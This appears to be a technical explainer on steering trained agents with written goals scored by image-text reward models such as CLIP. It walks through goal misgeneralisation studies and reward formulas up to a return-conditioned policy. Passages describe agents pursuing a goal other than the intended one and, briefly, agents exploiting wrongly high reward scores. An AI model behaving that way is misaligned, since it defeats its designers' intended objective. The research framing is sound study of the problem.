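# Steering trained agents with written instructions through image-text reward models

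## Agents, goals and held-out environments

A language-image reward model gives a numerical score for how well an image matches a sentence. The best-known example is CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with captions. Researchers use these scores to steer trained agents without changing their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A person writes a goal, the model scores the agent's camera image against it, and the score influences the agent's next action.

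The hope is that a written goal will still apply in places the agent has never seen, where habits from training may not.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Suppose an agent has to collect a coin in a video game. At each step it receives an observation, here the current screen, and picks an action such as running right or jumping. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. "Agent" means the policy together with the game character or robot body it controls. The environment consists of the platforms, monsters, coin and rules of the game. An episode is one attempt from start to finish.

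A reward is a number that the environment returns after each step. Suppose the coin pays 10 and everything else pays nothing. The return is the sum of rewards from the present step t to the end of the episode, T:

R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + ... + r_T

The return is 10 for an agent halfway through a level it will finish and 0 for an agent about to fall into lava.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions, and training adjusts its weights to make those that led to higher returns more likely. Imitation learning needs no reward. Engineers record an expert, either a person or another trained agent, and train the policy to choose the same action as the expert given the same observation. The simplest version is behavioural cloning. A return-conditioned policy also learns from recordings, but each recorded step is labelled with the return that followed it, and the policy takes a desired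 return as an extra input. Given an input of 10, it should act as in the recordings that earned 10.

None of this requires language, but designers who want an agent to follow instructions usually give the policy the instruction alongside the image. Such a policy is called text-conditioned. The robotic counterpart is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model that already processes images and text. It maps camera images and an instruction to motor commands. Most VLAs learn by imitation.

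### When the coin moves

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the coin game, CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether agents can handle levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left, and the coin is at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, and touching an obstacle kills the character. A level ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. A program can generate a practically unlimited number of levels, and agents trained on enough of them learn to play nearly perfectly.

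Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the ordinary levels, where the coin always sits beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin moved to a random reachable spot and nothing else changed. The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

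Some agents got the coin only because it was in their way, so a raw success rate overstates how often they pursued it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from skill at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

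Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, the agent keeps its skills but behaves as though it were pursuing a different reward from the one it was trained on. They contrast this with a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or flails. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path. One assumes that the agent is pursuing one of a list of candidate rewards, and the other that it is running a fixed routine with no aim. If the first makes the path more probable and the agent still earns little reward, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that the agent was goal-directed when its path ended where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when it got stuck. The calculation is intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching the agent.

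Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be able to do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. This matters a good deal for steering, because an outside signal could redirect an agent that has the skill but pursues the wrong goal.

The same thing happens in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze the target was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that the agent could not rely on its location. At test time the agent had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designers meant to reward, since the target in training had always been both yellow and a diagonal line.

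### Why a correct reward does not settle the goal

CoinRun's reward function correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin and for nothing else. But "get the coin" and "go right" produce the same behaviour on every training level, so the reward doesn't favour either goal. Shah and colleagues make the general point that two settings of a network's weights can score equally well on the training data and differ on the test data. The network's inductive biases and chance determine which one training produces. Running right is probably also easier to learn than recognising a coin and planning a route to it.

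More varied training helps, sometimes even when the change is small. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues scattered coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere. In the maze, the agent kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. In all of these cases the designers knew which coincidence they had to break, but they may not know this in a kitchen full of objects.

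### Why a fixed instruction may not settle it either

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent what the goal is. Suppose the policy receives the sentence "collect the coin" along with every screen. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, point out that the encoded sentence stays the same whatever the screen shows. It gives no sign that the agent has just run past the coin. (Their Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy receives a changing image-text score for this reason.)

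There is a more basic difficulty, which Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express in terms of information. Write v for what the camera sees, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The information that instruction and action share, once the scene is known, obeys

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after looking at the scene. If every training scene comes with one instruction, nothing remains uncertain, the right-hand side is zero, and the data cannot teach the policy to depend on the words. An agent that has only ever received "collect the coin" is the extreme case.

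Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. On the three groups of tasks where each scene goes with only one task, the policy succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time, close to the 92.0% to 98.8% of a policy trained with instructions. In the remaining group, where several tasks share the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% with instructions. So a policy can depend heavily on instructions, provided that its training data made them necessary.

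Even then the policy may not have learned what the words refer to. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the moved-coin test on six VLAs. They swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five went almost exclusively to the place where the object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

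To find out why the arm went back, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object in it. Three of the policies still went to the location of the scene's original task, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The three policies of the π family responded to the new instruction, but π0 and π0-FAST, and π0.5 in most episodes, went to where the newly named object had been during training. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the policy links an object's name to a remembered location.

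π0.5 is the most interesting case because its internal attention for the object's name did follow the object to its new position. Zhang and colleagues then blocked the direct route from instruction to action, leaving open the route through the image. On a stricter count, reaches to the moved object rose from 29 to 64 of 200. Blocking the route through the image instead reduced them to 0. In the original scenes, the policy still reached successfully in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. The policy had the visual information, but the direct route usually overrode it. For other policies, and for some objects even in π0.5, the information seems to be missing, and one cannot tell these cases apart just by watching the arm.

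### Two meanings of "without retraining"

Work on steering often advertises that it changes an agent's behaviour "without retraining". The phrase covers two rather different achievements.

Some policies are trained in advance to accept a language-based signal, so only the instruction or the environment is new at test time. Kim and colleagues trained their policy this way, using demonstrations paired with image-text scores. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used other AI models to expand about 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands, from "reach for the carrot" to pixel coordinates for the gripper, and trained robot policies on all of them. A separate model can then direct the robot with whichever style of command suits the moment. The weights do not change during use, but a large part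 of the work went into preparing the policy for its commands.

The phrase can also mean that the policy never trained on the signal and is steered by something outside it. In *DynaGuide*, Du and Song (2025) argue for this approach on the grounds that training a policy to accept goals requires knowing in advance which goals people will want. Their system combines a finished policy with a second model that predicts where a candidate action will lead. As the policy generates an action, the system nudges that action towards outcomes shown in images. DynaGuide therefore isn't itself an example of steering by sentence, but the same arrangement can be used with sentences. It leaves the policy unchanged, though the predictive model had to be trained on robot data.

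Steering a frozen policy from outside has a limit that training does not. The method in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) shifts probability among the motions the policy might produce, and a short derivation shows that a motion with zero probability stays at zero. The method can therefore make a rare skill common but cannot add a missing one. It is less clear how strictly this limit applies to other methods, since Du and Song report one behaviour on a real robot that they consider new. Still, the limit explains why it matters so much here whether an agent has the wrong aim or lacks a skill. The coin agent that runs right can plainly run and jump, and π0.5 can plainly grasp. Zhang and colleagues raised π0.5's success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% on one group of tasks, purely by adjusting how it generated its actions.

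### What can differ between training and test

A held-out environment is a test setting that differs from training in some stated way. The changes that matter for steering are these:

| What changes | In the coin game | For a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and background | New platforms, new scenery | New tabletop, lighting or clutter |
| Goal position | The coin lies mid-level | The cup stands somewhere else |
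| Object colour or shape | A blue gem replaces the coin | A bowl of another colour or size |
| Instruction wording | "Grab the coin" | "Lift the cup" for "pick up the cup" |
| Task | "Avoid the coin" | "Put the carrot in the sink" after training with a plate |
| Scene or robot | A different game | Another kitchen, camera angle, starting pose or arm |

Different changes to an environment make different demands on a policy. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by whether they alter what the robot sees, what the instruction says, what an expert would have to do, or some combination of these. New scenery alters only the image. Moving the coin also alters the right behaviour, so a policy that is perfectly robust to new scenery can still fail when the coin moves. When Gao and colleagues compared robot policies across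 13 types of change, the average correlation between results in different categories was 0.02, against 0.84 among purely visual changes. These figures are rough, because the main comparison covered three policies with five trials per condition, but they don't support the idea of a single general robustness.

Larger tests gave similar results. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the LIBERO tasks along seven dimensions. OpenVLA-OFT, an open robot policy, succeeded on 97.1% of the unchanged tasks and 92.4% with new backgrounds, but on 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% when the arm started from another pose. Newer policies have narrowed these gaps but not closed them. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 93.3% with new backgrounds, 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% from new starting poses. A policy evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on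 standard LIBERO and 80.03% across all the LIBERO-Plus variants.

An agent can also score well on reworded instructions without understanding them. OpenVLA-OFT still scored 81.5% when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions. They then deleted the instructions, and performance on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero. The model had largely ignored the text, which a test with new wording alone would not have revealed.

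A single row of the table can cover widely different success rates. Zhang and colleagues measured 85.8% success for π0.5 on the LIBERO-Plus layout test, which adds clutter or shifts the target. On the test that swaps the target with another object, the same policy's success rate was 16.6% on one group of tasks. The distance the target moved also mattered. π0.5 reached every target they had moved by less than 20 centimetres, but 24% of those they had moved by more than 30.

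## Scoring an image against a sentence

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that one can treat as an arrow in space. The score for an image and a sentence depends on the angle between their arrows.

### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million captioned images from the internet. They first trained a network to produce each image's caption word by word. This was slow, since people write many different captions for similar pictures. They switched to an easier task, picking out which caption in a batch belongs to which image, and training became much more efficient. Each step of this contrastive training works as follows:

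1. Take a batch of N images with their captions. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768.
2. Compute an embedding for every image and every caption, and scale each one to length 1.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between every image and every caption. This fills an N × N table, with N correct pairs on the diagonal and more than a billion wrong ones elsewhere.
4. Multiply the scores by a number k, which the model also learns, and convert each row into probabilities. For image i and caption j, with s_ij as their cosine, the probability is exp(k·s_ij) / Σ_m exp(k·s_im). Do the same for each column.
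5. Adjust both networks so that the correct pair becomes more probable in its row and its column.

Nobody has to label anything, because the other captions in the batch serve as the wrong answers.

### The cosine reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned CLIP into a reward in the simplest possible way. If E_I is the image network, E_T the text network, o the camera image and ℓ the sentence, then

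R(o, ℓ) = E_I(o) · E_T(ℓ) / (‖E_I(o)‖ ‖E_T(ℓ)‖)

The score is the cosine from step 3, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing it takes one frame and one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The model needs to embed the sentence only once, so each new frame requires just one pass through the image network.

In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and most of their values lay between roughly 0 and 0.4. A CLIP score of 0.3 may therefore be about as high as scores get in practice, even though the scale runs up to 1.

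The level of a score means little because training pushes the right caption to score higher than the other captions, not to reach a particular score. Adding the same constant c to every score in the table multiplies each term in step 4 by exp(k·c), which cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Small differences between scores can matter a lot. Radford and colleagues capped k at 100, and at that value a lead of 0.05 makes one caption about 148 times as probable as another.

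Another reason is that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in completely separate regions of the space, as *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed. The paper traces this separation to the untrained networks, whose outputs already fall into separate narrow cones, and finds that contrastive training preserves it. Even a perfect caption therefore stays some distance from its picture. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the positions of these cones vary arbitrarily between CLIP-style models, while the angles of texts relative to images stay largely the same.

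Comparing scores is informative. Hessel and colleagues took 32,000 images and paired each with a true caption and a copy of that caption with one thing swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But rewarding an agent requires a somewhat different comparison, between two frames scored against the same sentence, and consecutive frames from a robot's camera can differ much less than a bicycle and a motorcycle do.

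The arbitrary level of the scores is harmless for most uses in control. Adding 0.2 to every score does not change the ranking of candidate actions, or the best policy if all episodes have the same length. The level can matter when episodes can end early. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward per step teaches the agent to keep the pole up, regardless of the sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending for this reason.

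### Goal-baseline regularisation

A difference between two scores can still come from the wrong thing. If a shadow crosses the floor while the robot kneels, the image embedding moves, and the cosine may rise or fall with it. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed goal-baseline regularisation to filter out such changes. The user writes a second sentence describing the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the current frame, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the straight line through b and g. The reward is

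R = 1 − ½‖α·proj_L(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

Here proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g when both arrows have length 1. At α = 1 only the frame's position along the line affects the score. For values in between, the formula leaves the squared distance along the line unchanged and multiplies the squared distance from s to the line by (1 − α)².

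An invented example in three dimensions shows the effect. Let the sentence embeddings be g = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both are zero in the third coordinate, which can stand for lighting. Two frames have embeddings s1 = (0.8, 0.4, 0.447) and s2 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.742). The first two coordinates have the same ratio in both frames, but they are a quarter smaller in s2 because its third coordinate is larger and every embedding has length 1.

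The plain cosine with g is the first coordinate, so s1 scores 0.80 and s2 scores 0.60. To an agent, moving from s1 to s2 looks like a large step away from the goal. The full projection uses the line from b to g, which has direction (0.2, −0.6, 0). The closest point to s1 on this line is (0.86, 0.42, 0), which is 30% of the way from baseline to goal. For s2 it is (0.87, 0.39, 0), or 35% of the way. The squared distances to g are 0.196 and 0.169, and subtracting half of each from 1 gives the scores in the last column.

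| Frame | Plain cosine (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | Full projection (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| s2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The projection shrinks the gap from 0.20 to about 0.01, but it does not remove the lighting entirely. The gap also changes sign, because the shrunken coordinates of s2 are slightly nearer the goal.

The line between two sentences may miss something that matters. If the robot's balance affects the embedding in a direction that neither "a humanoid robot" nor "a humanoid robot kneeling" captures, full projection discards it along with irrelevant details such as shadows. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tuned α and found that most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

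### Comparing the goal with other captions

Another approach is to ask whether the goal sentence fits the frame better than a list of alternatives does. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compute

p = exp(E_I(o)·E_T(ℓ)/τ) / Σ_ℓ' exp(E_I(o)·E_T(ℓ')/τ)

where the embeddings have length 1, the sum runs over the goal and its alternatives, and τ is a small number that plays the part of 1/k in CLIP's training. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. This suits CLIP well, since it is the kind of comparison that CLIP was trained to make. A higher β prevents some false rewards at the price of missing some real successes.

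The reward depends on which alternatives are in the list. If the goal scores 0.28, two alternatives score 0.22 and 0.20, and τ is 0.01, then p is 0.997. Adding a third alternative that scores 0.27 lowers p to 0.73. With β at 0.9, the reward drops from 1 to 0, although neither the frame nor the goal has changed. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from other goals the agent could achieve in the same environment, and kept the list fixed during training so that the same frame would always get the same reward.

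In tasks on an Android phone, Baumli and colleagues trained better agents when the sentence described a screenshot of the opened app than when it was the command to open it. They suspect this is because internet captions describe pictures and are seldom commands. An instruction written for a person may therefore need rewriting as a description of the finished state.

With only one alternative caption, a designer can subtract the image's similarity to it from the image's similarity to the goal. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) scores a top-down view of the road in a driving simulator as half its similarity to "The road is clear with no car accidents" minus half its similarity to "Two cars have collided with each other on the road". This is close to full goal-baseline projection with the bad caption as the baseline, since both scores depend on the frame only through s·(g −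 b).

A fixed pair of captions cannot describe a specific danger, such as a cyclist about to swerve. When an object detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, Huang and colleagues' system passes a few recent frames to a larger VLM. The VLM writes a sentence about the present danger, and CLIP scores the current camera image against it. Because the sentence is based on several frames, the score can reflect some recent history even though CLIP processes only one image.

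### Embeddings that track progress

CLIP learned from still pictures with captions, and a caption such as "the drawer is open" describes the end of a task. Its training doesn't require a half-open drawer to score between a closed one and an open one, but an agent needs those intermediate scores to decide what to do next.

*VIP* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) trains an image network on videos of people doing everyday things, aiming to make the distance between embeddings reflect the time remaining. It treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and assigns a reward of −1 to every step before it. A frame's value is then minus the number of steps left, with distant steps counting for less. Training makes the negative distance between a frame's embedding and the goal's behave like this value by pulling the embeddings of the first and last frames together and requiring neighbouring frames'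 distances to the goal to differ by about one step. In a new video of someone completing a task, the distance to the goal should then fall smoothly.

VIP's reward is the change in closeness from one frame to the next:

r_t = S(o_(t+1), goal) − S(o_t, goal)

where S is the negative distance. Added up over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the closeness at the end minus the closeness at the start. An agent can't collect a growing total by opening and closing the drawer.

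VIP takes its goal as an image, so it does not by itself allow steering by sentence. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds language. It starts from CLIP's weights and continues training on EpicKitchen, which contains 90,000 captioned first-person clips filmed in people's kitchens. The training combines VIP's objective, with the final frame as the goal, and CLIP's objective, which matches the final frame to the caption. Because both use the final frame, progress towards it should also be progress towards the sentence. The two objectives are closely related, since *LIV* proves that if a video consists of one repeated frame, a language version of VIP's objective becomes CLIP's, up to a constant. The same recipe can adapt CLIP to a particular robot's demonstrations.

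VIP and LIV have no memory of frames outside the formula. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must pick and place several objects. The first and second picks can look nearly identical, though the robot has done more of the job by the second. A score computed from one frame cannot reflect this progress unless the frame shows the objects already moved.

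### Asking a model for a grade

Generative VLMs, which answer questions about images in text, can process many frames at once, so one can be shown a video and asked how complete the task is at each frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* that this fails when the frames are in order, because the model tends to give steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot is making progress.

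Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames of a video. The model receives the task description, the first frame as an anchor and the other frames in random order, and estimates how complete the task is in each frame, from 0 to 100 percent. The anchor is necessary because many videos look just as plausible backwards. On expert videos from 50 robot datasets, GVL's percentages followed the true order of the frames better than LIV's scores did. But later frames in a successful demonstration almost always show more progress, so this test gives little evidence of how well GVL scores attempts that stall. As described, GVL also needs the whole video, so it is better suited to grading finished attempts than to choosing the next action.

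Other methods from 2026 differ in what they ask the model and how much video they show it. *TOPReward* (2026) asks a video model whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score, so it doesn't rely on the model to write a sensible number. A prompt in *SOLE-R1* (2026) gives Gemini models the previous frame, the current frame and the last progress estimate, with a warning that the estimate may be wrong and that progress can go down.

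Some researchers instead train a VLM for grading. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that scores an entire episode from 1 to 5 at the end, along with a benchmark that tests many such graders. Lee and colleagues chose graded scores because, in three simulated tasks, agents learned faster from a trained progress score than from a trained yes-or-no one. Collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so the researchers made failures out of them by pairing a video with an instruction it doesn't fulfil, or by cutting it off early.

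In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three graders from the same VLM. One rates progress in eleven steps from 0 to 1, another judges whether the task is complete, and the third picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. All three can also receive the first frame of the episode for reference. The progress labels are based on elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a recording is labelled 0.5. On held-out recordings, the progress grader came within 0.2 of the label 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the untrained VLM. The gain is modest, and the labels are doubtful. *Yuheng* (2026) argues that labelling expert demonstrations by elapsed time makes graders overestimate progress when a robot stalls or undoes its work.

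Speed also limits where these graders are useful. Huang and colleagues say a large VLM takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond, while a car's control cycle takes 20 to 100 milliseconds, and they use their graders only during training. Wu and colleagues query their grader every few steps and reuse the last score in between. CLIP is much faster. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues could use it to score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card.

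| Method | What specifies the goal | What it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | A sentence | One frame | A number, mostly 0 to 0.4 |
| Goal-baseline | Goal and baseline sentences | One frame | A number up to 1 |
| Caption comparison | A sentence, alternatives and a threshold | One frame | 0 or 1 |
| VIP | A goal image | One frame, or two for the change | Closeness to the goal |
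| LIV | A sentence or goal image | One frame, or two for the change | Closeness to the goal |
| GVL | A sentence | A whole video, shuffled | A percentage for each frame |
| TOPReward | A sentence | A video | A probability of completion |
| RoboReward | A sentence | A whole episode | A score from 1 to 5 |
| Large Reward Models | A sentence | One or two frames, optionally the first frame too | Progress, completion or a preference |

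Language models can also write a reward as a program, for example one that measures the distance between a gripper and a cup. Such a program usually reads the positions from a simulator instead of scoring an image, so it needs information that a robot with only a camera doesn't have.

### EPIC distance

These scores come on different scales, so one cannot compare them by subtracting one from another. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure of agreement, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It ignores differences between two reward functions that cannot affect the best policy. These include adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number, and shaping, which means adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for a move from state s to state s'. Here Φ is any bounded function of the state, and γ is a discount factor just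 below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (The result for constants assumes episodes without an early end, as CartPole showed.)

To compute the distance, one first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes any shaping, then takes their correlation ρ over a chosen sample of transitions:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. VIP's reward, the change S(o') − S(o), equals (1 − γ)·S(o') plus the shaping term γS(o') − S(o). Rewarding an agent for getting closer is therefore equivalent to rewarding it for being close, and the EPIC distance between the two rewards is zero.

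The calculation is simple for tasks defined by a goal state, because the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, and the standard form only subtracts a constant. Rocamonde and colleagues could therefore correlate CLIP's scores with a person's labels of frames as "goal" or "not goal". The correlation is high when the average score of goal frames is well above that of other frames, relative to the spread of the scores.

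Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising one reward when the other is the true one. The guarantee requires the sample to cover the transitions that the optimised agents make. Covering unusual transitions means scoring inputs unlike those in a learned reward's training data, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the reward's values may be inaccurate there. Leaving these transitions out is no safer, because a few odd camera views with wrongly high scores would barely change the correlation over thousands of ordinary frames, yet an agent optimising the reward may seek out those views.

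## Feeding the score to an agent trained to follow it

The Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP; Kim et al., 2023) uses CLIP's plain cosine similarity to score the camera image against the written goal at every step. The score changes a number that the policy receives along with the image. The method works only for agents trained with this number, because the policy has to learn what it means and an ordinary behavior-cloned policy has no input for it.

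### Asking for a return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced the kind of policy that ARP builds on. They wrote each recorded episode as a sequence of return, state, action, return, state, action and so on. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT, then learned to predict each action from what came before it. At test time the user supplies the first return. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received from the return still wanted:

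R_(t+1) = R_t − r_t

If the request was for 10 and the agent has just earned 3, the next request is for 7.

In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a network on random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step until the walker reached the goal. When they then asked for the highest possible return at each node, the network produced the shortest paths, even though its data contained only random walks. Some of those walks had happened to take a quick route from a node to the goal, and their higher returns distinguished them from the rest.

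A return input helps pick out the better behaviour from recordings of mixed quality. On most of the simulated locomotion tasks it was tested on, the Decision Transformer did about as well as behaviour cloning on only the best part of the data, with the size of that part chosen in hindsight.

### Training the policy

ARP's recordings are less mixed. For each game, Kim and colleagues trained an expert with reinforcement learning on 500 levels for 200 million steps, using the game's own reward. They recorded 500 of its episodes in CoinRun and 1,000 in the mazes. They then replaced the game's reward with r_t, CLIP's score for the recorded frame o_t and a sentence ℓ, such as "The goal is to collect the coin". The return R_t is the undiscounted sum of these scores from step t to the end of the episode.

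The policy π learns to copy the expert's action a*_t, given the images so far and the return:

L_π = E[ Σ_t l(π(o_≤t, R_t), a*_t) ]

Here l measures the mismatch between the two actions, using cross-entropy for button presses and squared error for continuous movements. The method is behavioural cloning with one extra input.

In the games, the policy is a two-layer transformer that receives the last four steps, each in the order image, return, action. A separate pre-trained network encodes the images. Kim and colleagues divide all returns by 1,000 to stabilise training, and they give the transformer a second task, predicting the return:

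L = E[ Σ_t ( CE(â_t, a*_t) + λ·(R̂_t − R_t)² ) ]

The first term is the cross-entropy between the predicted and expert actions. The second penalises wrong predictions of the return, and is meant to make the policy rely more on the return. The weight λ is 0.01 in CoinRun and 0.001 in the mazes.

Chen and colleagues found no benefit from predicting returns in the Decision Transformer. It seems to matter for ARP, because without the return-prediction term, a better-tuned CLIP no longer improved performance in held-out levels. It isn't obvious why. After the first of the four steps, the network already has the previous return, and R_t = R_(t−1) − r_(t−1), so predicting the next return amounts to reproducing CLIP's score for the previous frame. At the first step, the network has only the image, so it must estimate how much of the episode is left.

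Errors in estimating the return are much larger than errors in estimating the score. If the division by 1,000 applies here too, an error of 5 in the return adds 0.000025 to the squared error, while guessing a score of 0.25 when it is really 0.24 adds 0.0000000001. The extra term therefore probably teaches the policy more about the time remaining than about CLIP's scores.

### Choosing and updating the target

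At deployment, the weights stay fixed and the agent runs in a loop:

1. Choose a target return. Kim and colleagues used the 90% quantile of the returns in the demonstrations for the games, and the 50% quantile for a robot task.
2. Give the policy the recent images, actions and target returns, and carry out the action it picks.
3. Score the frame against the sentence with CLIP.
4. Update the target with the score, and go back to step 2.

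Kim and colleagues write that the target is "recursively updated" from the score, but they give no formula. They probably subtract each score from the target, as the Decision Transformer does with rewards, since consecutive returns in ARP's training data are related in exactly this way. If so, a frame's score first affects the action taken on the next frame.

The choice of target is a compromise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a low target may lead the agent to imitate mediocre episodes, while a very high one may be unlike anything in the data. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of Decision Transformers still generally set the initial target above the highest possible return to encourage better behaviour. Kim and colleagues kept their targets within the range of their demonstrations.

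This policy receives the instruction's score but never the sentence or its embedding, so two sentences that scored the same on every frame would produce the same behaviour. A user redirects the agent by changing the sentence that CLIP compares with the screen, which changes the scores the policy receives.

Those numbers have to stay on the scale the policy was trained on. Suppose a policy trained on the coin sentence, with scores around 0.25 per step, now receives a sentence about a blue gem, with scores around 0.22. After 100 steps the target has fallen by 22 instead of 25, and that difference of 3 is how much it fell in 12 steps of ordinary play during training. The arbitrary level of CLIP's scores doesn't matter for ranking candidate actions, but here it changes the target the policy receives.

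### A world model for the robot arm

For a simulated arm that has to pick up a cup, Kim and colleagues replaced the transformer with a recurrent state-space model. This is a world model, a network that keeps a compact internal state and learns to predict how that state changes with each action. The new state depends on the previous state and action, the current image and the target return:

s_t ~ f(s_t | s_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t, R_t)

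The policy then picks its action from s_t alone. Training minimises the sum over time of

−ln p(z_t | s_t) − ln p(R_t | s_t) − ln p(a*_t | s_t) + w·KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

The first term makes the state retain enough detail to reconstruct z_t, the encoded image. The second does the same for the return, and the third trains the policy to choose the expert's action. In the last term, q_t is the distribution of states computed with the new image and return, and p_t is the distribution predicted from the previous state and action alone. KL measures how far apart they are, and w is a weight. Minimising this term keeps the state predictable.

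The return is represented somewhat more reliably here than in the transformer, because the state only has to preserve a return it has already received, while the transformer has to predict each return before receiving it.

The demonstrations also differ from those in the games. A scripted controller supplied 100 of them. The policy learned to output how far the gripper should move to reach the next key point of the motion.

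### Tuning CLIP on the demonstrations

CLIP learned from internet pictures, and its scores can be misleading on game screens or simulated kitchens, so Kim and colleagues also tested ARP with a tuned CLIP. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and added an adapter, a small two-layer network, to both the image and the text encoder. The adapter also receives features from CLIP's intermediate layers, and a weighted sum combines its output with the original features. This limits how much tuning on a few hundred demonstrations can change those features. For CoinRun, tuning took about an hour and a half on one GPU, and training the policy took about four hours on two.

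The adapters learn from two losses:

L_FT = L_VIP + β·L_IDM

with β at 1.5 in CoinRun and 2.0 in the mazes. The first loss adapts VIP's training objective, putting the sentence in place of the goal image. Writing r(o) for the score of frame o against the sentence, it is

L_VIP = (1 − γ)·E[−r(o_1)] + log E[exp(r(o_t) + 1 − γ·r(o_(t+1)))]

The second term is large when a frame scores too high compared with the frame after it. Minimising it pushes earlier scores down and later ones up, so the score rises over the episode. The first term raises the score of the opening frame, which the second would otherwise push down without limit. Together, the two terms should make the score climb smoothly towards the goal.

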